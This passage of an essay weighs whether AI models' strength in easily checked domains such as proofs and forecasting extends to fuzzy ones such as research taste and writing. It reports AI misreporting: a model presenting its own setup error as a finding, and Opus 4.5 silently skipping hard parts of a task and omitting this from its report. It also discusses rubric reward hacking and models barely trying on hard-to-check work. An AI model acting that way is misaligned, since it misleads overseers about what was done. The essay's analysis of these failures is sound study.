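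More famous problems followed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured that, however points are arranged on a flat sheet, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that the number of pairs can grow faster than he conjectured.

In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the proof shows a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The case with no outside force is still open. An OpenAI model checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step. The proof is 166 pages long, and a week after the announcement Aaronson thought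 that probably nobody had yet read and understood it.

The model's proof builds on an approach by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and there is a dispute about how much credit belongs to others who were working on the problem. An expert also guided Claude through the work on the Riemann hypothesis in November.

OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for the Navier–Stokes proof, enough to pay 75 mathematicians $200,000 each for a year. By Achille and Soatto's standard, that expense makes the proof weaker evidence of general reasoning, but no budget would have been large enough to find it by blind search.

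On these problems, the models are compared with every specialist who had worked on them for decades. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) recalls that three years earlier, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. Aaronson, a computer scientist, no longer expects anyone to need his help proving a theorem.

### Choosing what to prove

People had posed all three of these problems long before an AI system solved them. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that posing them was at least as important as solving them. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), he wrote that automating proof would not end mathematics, just as automating numerical calculation and most algebra had not. He added that mathematicians would still have to ask good questions and open new fields.

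Ord's argument about questions starts from how many there are. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are 50⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁰², possible lines of 60 characters. Most are gibberish, but if even one in 10⁵⁰ were a meaningful statement, there would be 10⁵² statements. A machine that settled one every microsecond since the Big Bang would have finished only about 4 × 10²³. A perfect prover that picked its statements blindly would therefore almost certainly never reach an interesting one, much as Levin's search almost never reaches a useful program.

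Mathematicians somehow go almost straight to the good questions, as a strong chess player goes straight to a few promising moves. Recognising a good question would not be enough, because there isn't time to look at all the bad ones.

Ord also tries to measure how much of the work is in the question. If a theorem takes 100 bits to write down, the corresponding yes-or-no question already contains 99 of them, and the answer adds only one. This counts information correctly but is a poor measure of difficulty. A random string of symbols contains many bits but is useless as a question, and the single bit that answered the Navier–Stokes question took decades to find.

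The history of new fields is better evidence. Nothing prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing probability theory, and Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas of higher-dimensional and curved geometry to Euclid in an afternoon. Yet nobody thought of them for about two thousand years. The delay can't have been due to an inability to follow long arguments.

Ord says there is very little evidence on whether AI systems are good or bad at asking questions. Without a good test of this skill, developers also have no good reward for training it, so a model would have to pick it up from mathematical texts or from learning to prove things.

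A model that can write long proofs may have picked up some judgment about what is worth working on, because it has to choose many smaller results to prove along the way, and a poor choice wastes a lot of work. But it finds out fairly soon whether a smaller result helps to finish the proof, while it may take decades to learn whether a new field was worth opening. Tests of how well models choose experiments in AI research have begun to appear, but those experiments also give results quickly.

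### Forecasting

Forecasting takes practice, but anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known. ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems' forecasts with those of the public and superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, some of the questions come from prediction markets and others are generated automatically from databases of, for example, share prices.

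One way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (The scores from Tetlock's tournament count both outcomes, so they are twice as large.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model in the sample, a score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would close the gap in 15 months, around late 2026.

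In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. One of them, Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and makes the final forecast.

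Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Superforecasters complain in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the AI systems answer entirely different questions from the ones the humans answered. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, which adds uncertainty. The superforecasters also think AI systems do well on weather, sport and finance partly because they have better access to data.

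The two kinds of question give different results. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 superforecasters were clearly ahead on market questions, scoring 80.3 against 75.8 for the best AI system (higher is better). AI systems did best on questions about long data series.

But the market questions may not measure much judgement either. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price, so they can get a decent score by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested would have scored better by doing so. Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since some forecasters would appear to beat the price by chance, and found none that reliably did. Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest.

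Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extended earlier trends to July 2026 and estimated that the best AI systems should score about 31, compared with 36 for the top professionals, and should reach parity in another six months. Some top superforecasters told the blog that they were no longer confident of beating AI. So the best AI systems are probably level with superforecasters on data questions, and any human lead on other questions is small and shrinking.

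### Freelance and office work

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark that compares AI agents with freelancers on 240 real projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Evaluators compare the agent's result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

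When the index began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the rate at 16.1%.) Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Part of the gain came from better software around the models, and newer models would probably do better. Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six.

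Models fall similarly short on research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which still counts as failure because an employee would have to revise such work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested the next versions of both models along with four others, and none met the employee standard.

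Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy.

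An all-or-nothing standard makes such weaknesses look larger. Suppose a project has ten independent requirements and the client rejects it if any one of them is missing. The chance of acceptance is

*q*¹⁰

where *q* is the chance of meeting each requirement. A model that meets each one 65% of the time would satisfy the client on 1.3% of projects, and one that meets each 95% of the time would satisfy the client on 60%. In this simple model, a rise in the acceptance rate from 2.5% to 15.8% needs *q* to rise only from 69% to 83%. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows how models can be quite good at most parts of a job, fail nearly all of it, and then improve very fast. Epoch's staff have already seen one task cross the line. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

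High scores would not mean that a model could do the whole job either, because employees often have to work out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the Remote Labor Index and similar tests use well-defined tasks that come with most of what the worker needs.

### Business plans, poetry and knowing when to stop

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tried Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a wider range of work. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which Mollick defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people.

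Mollick asked Fable to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan at the end of a semester.

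Students are an easier comparison than experienced founders, and writing a plan doesn't show that Fable could run a business. Mollick stopped the experiment before launch, partly because he worried that customers would pay for something poor, so it is unknown whether Fable could have handled tasks such as a refund request. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

Fable also rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a web page for each of the 35 major works on Auden's list. Mollick found no major errors and thought the project would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless, and the second included a childish game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable wrote confident interpretations that didn't account for what Auden had said about the poem. Each problem took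 only minutes to fix, but Fable had not detected any of them.

Mollick wonders whether the instructions were at fault. That seems unlikely for the first version, because the original request asked for something fun and engaging. It is harder to judge whether the instructions were to blame for the bells, since an adult and a child can both reasonably call a game fun.

A Chinese news report on Mollick's tests, 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), describes a different kind of failure. Fable led a group of AI agents that built 328 virtual worlds of uneven quality in two days. Mollick told it to stop making new ones and polish those it had. A few days later, he sent some agents to investigate, and they found that Fable had set up an internal bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook. A person with much less ability would probably have known that this was too much. According to the same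 report, Mollick's first impression of a research paper Fable wrote was that it was better than one would expect from a second-year PhD student.

### Driving

Self-driving cars, by contrast, are highly skilled, mostly because of practice at the task itself. *Fortune* reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

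A person who drives 13,500 miles a year, about the average in the United States, would take 20,000 years to cover that distance. The driverless miles are a record of performance as well as training, but they give an idea of how much experience the company can collect. Nobody has shown that a model could learn to drive by practising proofs.

The same cars have had trouble with construction closures. In November, California barred them from freeways after several entered a closed section and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and its cars continued to drive on city streets. Almost any human driver understands what a row of patrol cars across the road means, even the first time they see one. More general reasoning would help in unfamiliar situations like this.

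### A prediction from March 2025

Before most of these results, Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) that reinforcement learning on language models would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Ruthenis expected models to become reliable tools for some fixed tasks and to fail badly outside them. Their competence would extend only slightly beyond each task, so a model could be superb at one task and hopeless at a very similar one.

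Ruthenis expected that AI would not solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, this might invalidate the other predictions. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has made much more progress than Ruthenis expected, so by Ruthenis's own standard the other predictions should now carry less weight.

Ruthenis was largely wrong about what models would be able to do. Fable 5.2 turned Mollick's small USB keyboard into a game console, although Mollick could find no public instructions for this. It also produced a business plan and a literature course, both well outside mathematics. These abilities may not come from generalization, because developers now also train models directly on fuzzy tasks, with other models as graders. But Ruthenis had considered training with AI feedback and expected it to bring only a limited, one-time gain. The rise in the automation rate for freelance work, from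 2.5% to 4.2%, then 8.3%, then 15.8%, does not look like a one-time gain.

The prediction is harder to test as a claim about cause. A writer on the forum LessWrong reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was very good at software design, and that each model had been better at it than the last. The writer understood that the main difference between these models was more reinforcement learning. Since the quality of a design is hard to check, this looks like transfer from work that is easy to check to work that is not.

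Another participant saw no mystery in it, because AI companies probably score designs with model-written rubrics. They also suggested that a model needs good design to finish a large programming task. That seems plausible, because later changes to a confusingly structured program will break things and the tests will fail, so an automatic check can reward good design without measuring it. In that case, "easy verification" covers more than it appears to, and the software results neither confirm nor refute Ruthenis's claim.

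Jay Kruer, a programmer, defended a view close to Ruthenis's after the Navier–Stokes proof. Kruer's *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* argues that pure mathematics is the best possible case for AI because the theorem is already an exact specification, mathematicians have examined it for decades, and Lean can check the result. Most work lacks these advantages. Writing an exact specification can take more effort than doing the job. Kruer estimates that a typical processor project has about three times as many engineers specifying and checking the design as creating it. The alternative is for people to review everything, which is slow and lets some errors through.

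Kruer is probably right that having to check models' work will limit how much companies hand over to them. That might make useful automation lag behind ability, but Kruer also claims that the models' ability is itself limited, because small changes to a familiar type of task cause outright failure. Kruer's main evidence is that software companies still employ weak engineers who would score far below the models on benchmarks. But companies might keep these engineers because they know the company's systems, or because someone has to take responsibility. Mollick's tests also count against the claim, although they are one person's trials and Mollick sometimes had to correct the model.

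Ruthenis was closer to the truth about judgement. Ruthenis wrote that models can't recognise which of their own ideas are good, and that this problem had seemed easy to fix for years. Fable's bell-ringing game and Astra's "finding" about failed runs are failures of this kind. Ruthenis also doubted that faster proofs would bring new paradigms in mathematics, because new paradigms are hard to verify. Ord reached much the same conclusion more than a year later.

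### Four explanations for a gap

When a model does worse than people in some domain, it may lack a learned heuristic that they have. It may also lack information, tools or memory. Alternatively, the test may measure the wrong thing, or developers may have put less effort into training the model for that domain. These explanations make different predictions, so researchers can sometimes tell them apart.

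If the problem is access, giving the model what it lacks should close the gap. Scale AI's talk *New Frontier of AI* reports that 70% to 80% of failures in one test of agents that work with images came from misperceiving the image rather than faulty reasoning. Misperception could also cause a good part of the gap in architecture or animation. A model also usually starts each task without last month's corrections, which a new employee would remember. But missing access does not explain the crowded chart, because Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the right style.

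If the problem is how performance is measured, a different test should give a different result, as happened with the two kinds of forecasting question. The Remote Labor Index may also understate how close models are to people, since a second freelancer would presumably fall short of the first on some projects too. Mollick's judgements could overstate it, because an impressed reader may overlook faults that a paying customer would find.

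When two tasks are equally easy to check but a model is much better at one, the most likely explanation is training effort. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on Epoch's software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, but call it bad at software engineering. Both results only compare models with one another, but they show that a model can be unusually weak in a checkable field. Such gaps can close quickly. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the card-based video game Slay the Spire to winning more than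 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

A failure can be attributed to a missing heuristic once missing information, an unfair test and neglected training have been ruled out. Astra's mistake with the failed runs is a good candidate. An experienced researcher who sees 22% of runs come back empty will suspect the setup first, having made that mistake before. But a careful reasoner without that experience could have found the fault by looking at a few of the empty runs, so the mistake might equally be a lapse in reasoning. A missing heuristic is a more likely explanation for failures of taste in poetry or web design, where no obvious check would have revealed the problem.

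The table compares each domain with the claim that AI lags in fuzzy domains and leads in checkable ones.

| Domain | Is success easy to check? | Best AI systems compared with people | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proving theorems** | Yes | Ahead of specialists on several famous problems | Yes |
| **Planning research and designing graphics** | No | Below Epoch's employees | Yes |
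| **Presenting literature well** | No | Accurate, but needed a professor's corrections | Yes |
| **Writing a business plan** | No | Comparable to a good MBA team | Partly |
| **Forecasting** | Yes, after a wait | Close to superforecasters | Partly |
| **Freelance projects** | It varies | Below professionals on most projects | Unclear |
| **Ordinary driving** | Yes | Far fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Yes |
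| **Driving near freeway closures** | Yes | Mistakes that few human drivers would make | No |

The claim holds as a tendency. The models' largest leads over people are all in domains where success is easy to check, and no fuzzy domain in the table has a comparable lead. But models still fail at some easily checked tasks, as the freeway closures show, and they can improve quickly in fuzzy domains. The freelance figures are inconclusive until someone separates the projects that a client can check with a simple test from those that depend on the client's taste.

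## Can the missing heuristics be trained into a model?

Developers can train a model directly on writing essays and research plans, instead of waiting for skill at proofs to transfer, provided that something scores the results. People are too slow to do all the scoring. With 8,000 requests and eight answers to each, a single pass through the training data produces 64,000 answers, and an expert who spent five minutes on each would need more than two and a half years of full-time work. Developers therefore usually have another language model do the scoring, so the results depend heavily on how good that model's judgement is.

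### From a vague request to a score

A judge model gives more consistent scores when it has a rubric, but it is hard to write a good rubric for a request like "explain machine learning", because good answers could contain so many different things. Zhang and colleagues, who found no useful transfer from mathematics, designed their main method, QUBRIC, to deal with this. It rewrites the request as well as producing the rubric:

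1. Four strong "teacher" models answer the original request, and another model extracts the key points that a full answer should contain.
2. The request becomes a specific scenario in which a good answer has to work out one or two of those points.
3. A model compares a teacher's answer to the new request with an answer from the model in training, and turns whatever the weaker answer lacks into criteria.
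4. During training, the model produces eight answers to each request, and a judge model marks every criterion as met or not met.
5. A formula turns the marks into a reward, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

Each criterion should contain the fact the judge has to look for. A judge can easily check whether an answer "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". If the criterion is only that the explanation be scientifically accurate, the judge has to know the science.

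The formula is

reward = 0.3 × (share of general criteria met) + 0.7 × (share of this request's criteria met)

The general criteria cover things like safety and formatting, and important criteria count for more than optional ones. Suppose a request has two critical criteria worth 3 points each and an optional one worth 1. An answer that meets one critical criterion and the optional one earns 4 of the 7 points. If it also meets all the general criteria, its reward is 0.3 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.7.

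Zhang and colleagues compared QUBRIC with rubric training on the original, unrewritten requests:

| | Difficult requests | Creative writing | Moral reasoning | Legal work | Story puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 71.0 | 51.6 | 50.7 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| **Rubrics, original requests** | 68.6 | 51.2 | 53.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| **QUBRIC** | 76.5 | 58.9 | 56.6 | 62.8 | 68.8 |

The average score on the last three subjects rose by 6.3 points, even though the training data did not target them. Practice on open-ended requests therefore transferred to other kinds of work, but practice on mathematics had not. In the legal test, scores rose by 12.6 points on open-ended writing but by only 3.2 on case analysis that depends on legal knowledge. This is consistent with the training teaching the model to argue better without teaching it much law.

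Rewriting the requests was essential, since rubrics alone left the model slightly worse on difficult requests. But careless rewriting can ruin the training. When the rewriting model only narrows a request, it often refers to a guideline or document that doesn't exist. The rubric then tests whether the trained model refuses to answer, so every answer fails and the model has nothing to learn from.

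These are single runs, and the judge had about seven times as many parameters as the model being trained. QUBRIC may mostly transfer judgement that stronger models already have, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

### Learning from one's own judgement

A model without a teacher might still improve if it can recognise good work better than it can produce it, as many readers can with novels. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* with Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained to follow instructions. The model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and picked a winner. GPT-5.2, serving as an outside judge, rated the winners above stories the model wrote in a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model. These models could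 evidently do some assessment without the specialised part for assessing ideas that Harth had argued language models lack.

The researchers then used this ability for training. The model writes eight stories, a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs, and each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats.

Training on a fixed rubric soon stops working. When Motwani and colleagues tried it, the judge's scores rose steadily, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a worse outcome with ordinary judge models, in which the trained models' scores from their own judge kept rising but their scores from a more reliable judge later began to fall.

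Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, to see when the stories would start to get worse. Performance on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps, before the model learns to exploit any one of them. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

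Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and on average they preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to those of an untrained model twice its size in 40% of comparisons, up from 12% before training. The method improved scores on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric.

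Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons, but when it graded stories one at a time against a rubric, it scored the original model slightly higher, 40.8 points to 40.0. The human result is more convincing because the annotators had no part in the training.

A better judge helps more. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, used judges that reason in writing before they give a score. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on hard mathematics problems without showing the judge the answers, and measured the average score on five mathematics contests:

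| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| **None (starting model)** | 35.2 |
| **Best ordinary reward model** | 36.1 |
| **The starting model itself, reasoning as a judge** | 38.8 |
| **A 32-billion-parameter judge** | 41.9 |
| **The same judge after training on this model's answers** | 43.4 |

The judge itself seems to rely on learned heuristics. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the large judge on a different model's answers, the score was 41.1 or 40.4, lower than with no special training. The judge had apparently learned to spot one particular model's mistakes.

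In a separate run on ordinary chat requests, the small model acted as its own judge, and its creative writing score rose from 6.9 to 14.7. One ordinary reward model did slightly better, at 15.8, so the advantage of reasoning judges is less clear for tasks with no right answer.

Self-judging can only train a model towards standards it already has. A model that can tell a gripping story from a dull one can learn to write more gripping stories. But if it rates a childish bell-ringing game as suitable for a literature course, as Fable's did, self-judging will reward it for producing more games like that.

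### Two tests of research taste

*TastyBench* divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure something close to each.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In 17% of cases, they had disagreed because one of them had misread the proposal, and in 23% because they had different expectations about what would work.

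Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researcher felt strongly confident about, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which other researchers agreed with the label an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

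Fable 5 did much worse, however, when both proposals answered the same question. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. A score that far below half suggests a consistent mistake. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question, even though the models' instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this. Part of the gap may therefore come from a heuristic the models have learned too well, probably from years of training to follow instructions, rather than from one they lack. Extra reasoning also helped, as Fable 5 scored only 48% at low effort.

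The other benchmark measures results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The score compares how much computing the two sides need to reach the same result:

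compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

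The experts were still better at telling real improvements from chance, which sounds like a learned heuristic. The strongest of them first measured how much results vary by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Neither the models' 540 solutions nor the experts' solutions had a component that was new to the research literature.

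Opus 5, one of several models tested on both benchmarks, did about as well as guessing on TASTE, but its multiplier on four of the TasteVal problems was 1.12, about the same as the best expert's.

The difference makes sense because TASTE measures agreement with experts, while TasteVal measures whether experiments worked. If researchers are wrong about a proposal, a model that rates it correctly loses points on TASTE. Scientists have made large mistakes before. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) mentions the ether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. A model that correctly rejected the ether would have done badly on a test of agreement with those physicists.

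TasteVal avoids this problem by using only tasks where a program can score each attempt in minutes. The model also learns from every experiment, whereas on TASTE it makes one judgement without feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on those four problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. The drop does fit the pattern that models do best where they can check their own progress. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can find a good problem that nobody has proposed.

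### Would examples from people be enough?

Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), thinks a lack of research taste need not prevent AI from doing human-level research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. If poor research taste holds the model back, Leike suggests, developers can probably create examples of good taste and train the model to imitate them. Imitation is unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it copies, but this model only needs to match them.

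Models can learn to imitate research writing. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes training a judge to estimate whether an answer came from a collection of good answers, then rewarding a model for answers the judge rates as likely to be genuine. The trained model was better than strong general models at fooling human experts with abstracts of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. But an abstract can look genuine even if the project it describes isn't worth doing.

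Expert examples are expensive to collect, but a large AI company could easily afford thousands of them. TASTE required about 90 hours of scoring and discussion in total for 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. At that rate, 8,000 pairs would take one person about four years of full-time work.

Making sure that the examples teach taste is harder. If two researchers agree only 53% of the time, a model that learns from one of them may mostly learn that person's preferences. When Baig and colleagues put examples of researchers' choices in the prompt, only some models improved, and many relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training on many examples might work better than putting a few in the prompt, but it could teach the same shortcuts.

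In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that training on one hard-to-check benchmark improves performance on others very much, because if it did, models would probably be much stronger already. The creator added that taste may generalise more in future. QUBRIC's gains in law and moral reasoning are some evidence of such transfer, but they come from a single method and a fairly small model.

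Leike acknowledges that Anthropic's work on hard fuzzy tasks made little progress in 2025. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had human labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If so, reinforcement learning that rewards longer thought wouldn't help, and imitation might be the only option.

Leike's fallback is to let models try many ideas, including ones a person with taste would reject, and then filter the results. Suppose one in four of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in twenty of a model's. To find four good ideas, the researcher has to try 16 and the model 80. If tests wrongly approve 5% of bad ideas, the researcher will end up with four good ideas and probably no more than one bad one, while the model will end up with four good ones and about four bad ones. Leike proposes repeating the tests, which would remove most of the remaining bad ideas, but only if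 a bad idea that passes once is unlikely to pass again for the same reason.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that errors in AI research will often have the same cause, because copies of one model share the same weights and training data. The copies will tend to make the same mistakes and overlook them in each other's work. A reader of Leike's essay similarly objected that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field staffed by one model would lose that protection.

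Training adds another problem. Reviewers penalise the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they don't notice. Suppose that a model's work contains eight obvious errors and two subtle ones per hundred pages, and that reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. Suppose also that training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it:

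| Errors per hundred pages | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Obvious** | 8 | 0.8 |
| **Subtle** | 2 | 1.8 |
| **Caught by reviewers** | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| **Missed by reviewers** | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The work has improved, and reviewers even miss fewer errors than before. But they now catch about a third of the errors instead of three quarters, and because they find so few, they may conclude that the work is almost flawless. In this example, the only harm from training is that it can make reviewers overconfident. If training also teaches the model to make weak arguments persuasive, reviewers can miss more errors too.

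Ryan Greenblatt describes something like this from experience in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which is mostly about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and run some further tests. The model often skipped substantial parts of the project, usually difficult ones that a program couldn't easily check, and didn't mention this in its report. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

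Greenblatt suspects that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks is the main cause. If a grader scores a failed attempt lower than a silent omission, training rewards the omission. Having a second copy of the model review the work is an imperfect safeguard, because a write-up can lead it to accept unfinished work as complete. Greenblatt found that runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer while accomplishing less. This is one person's account of unusually demanding work, and the proposed cause is a guess, but the same mechanism spoiled the stories produced by training on a fixed rubric.

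Leike's essay partly answers these worries. It argues that developers can read and understand what a human-level model does because it works in their own field. Progress in several areas of alignment research is also measurable, and where it isn't, people can write a rubric, see how models exploit it, and revise it. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would be much smaller within a year, but thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree.

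Revising a rubric works only if somebody eventually notices that it has failed. Readers and customers will provide some evidence about a novel or a business plan. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about judgements that an AI system is safe, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be a disaster. They see two possible solutions. Developers could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check reliably, though someone still has to combine the parts. Or they could train a model on tasks that people judge well and rely on transfer to tasks that people judge badly. Developers would then have to predict the transfer, since they could not measure performance on the harder tasks.

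### Low scores without a missing skill

A model can improve for a long time before anyone finds it useful. Suppose a job takes an hour, checking the model's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt means doing the whole job by hand. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, using it takes 84 minutes on average. At 50% it takes an hour, and at 90% it takes 36 minutes. A user who looks only at time saved would see no benefit as the success rate rose from 10% to 50%, then a large one soon afterwards.

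A sudden rise in a model's usefulness is weak evidence that it has just acquired a missing heuristic, and a lack of usefulness is weak evidence that it has learned nothing. TasteVal may contain an example of a sudden rise that came from steady improvement. The quality of models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no clear change of pace, while the compute multiplier suddenly began to grow much faster. If an expert gets 90% of the way to a final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the rest, a model that takes 40 hours to reach the 90% mark has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. A model that reaches the full score in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1, which is four times as high, although its result is only 11% better.

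A model may also have a skill and not use it. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt observed that models seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual work and writing. To separate effort from ability, researchers could give a model equally difficult tasks under two descriptions. If the model completed 60% of a set of coding tasks when the client was described as a hospital, but only 40% of a matched set when the client was described as an advertising company, the gap would suggest a difference in effort rather than ability.

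The other result would show that the model could do better, whereas the 40% alone might suggest that it lacked a skill the work requires. The same comparison could help with other apparent gaps, such as dull essays, but only if the model performs below its ability under one description and not the other. If it performed below its ability on every essay, however the request was worded, its scores would look the same as those of a model that couldn't write.

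## Can a system plan well in one domain and not in another?

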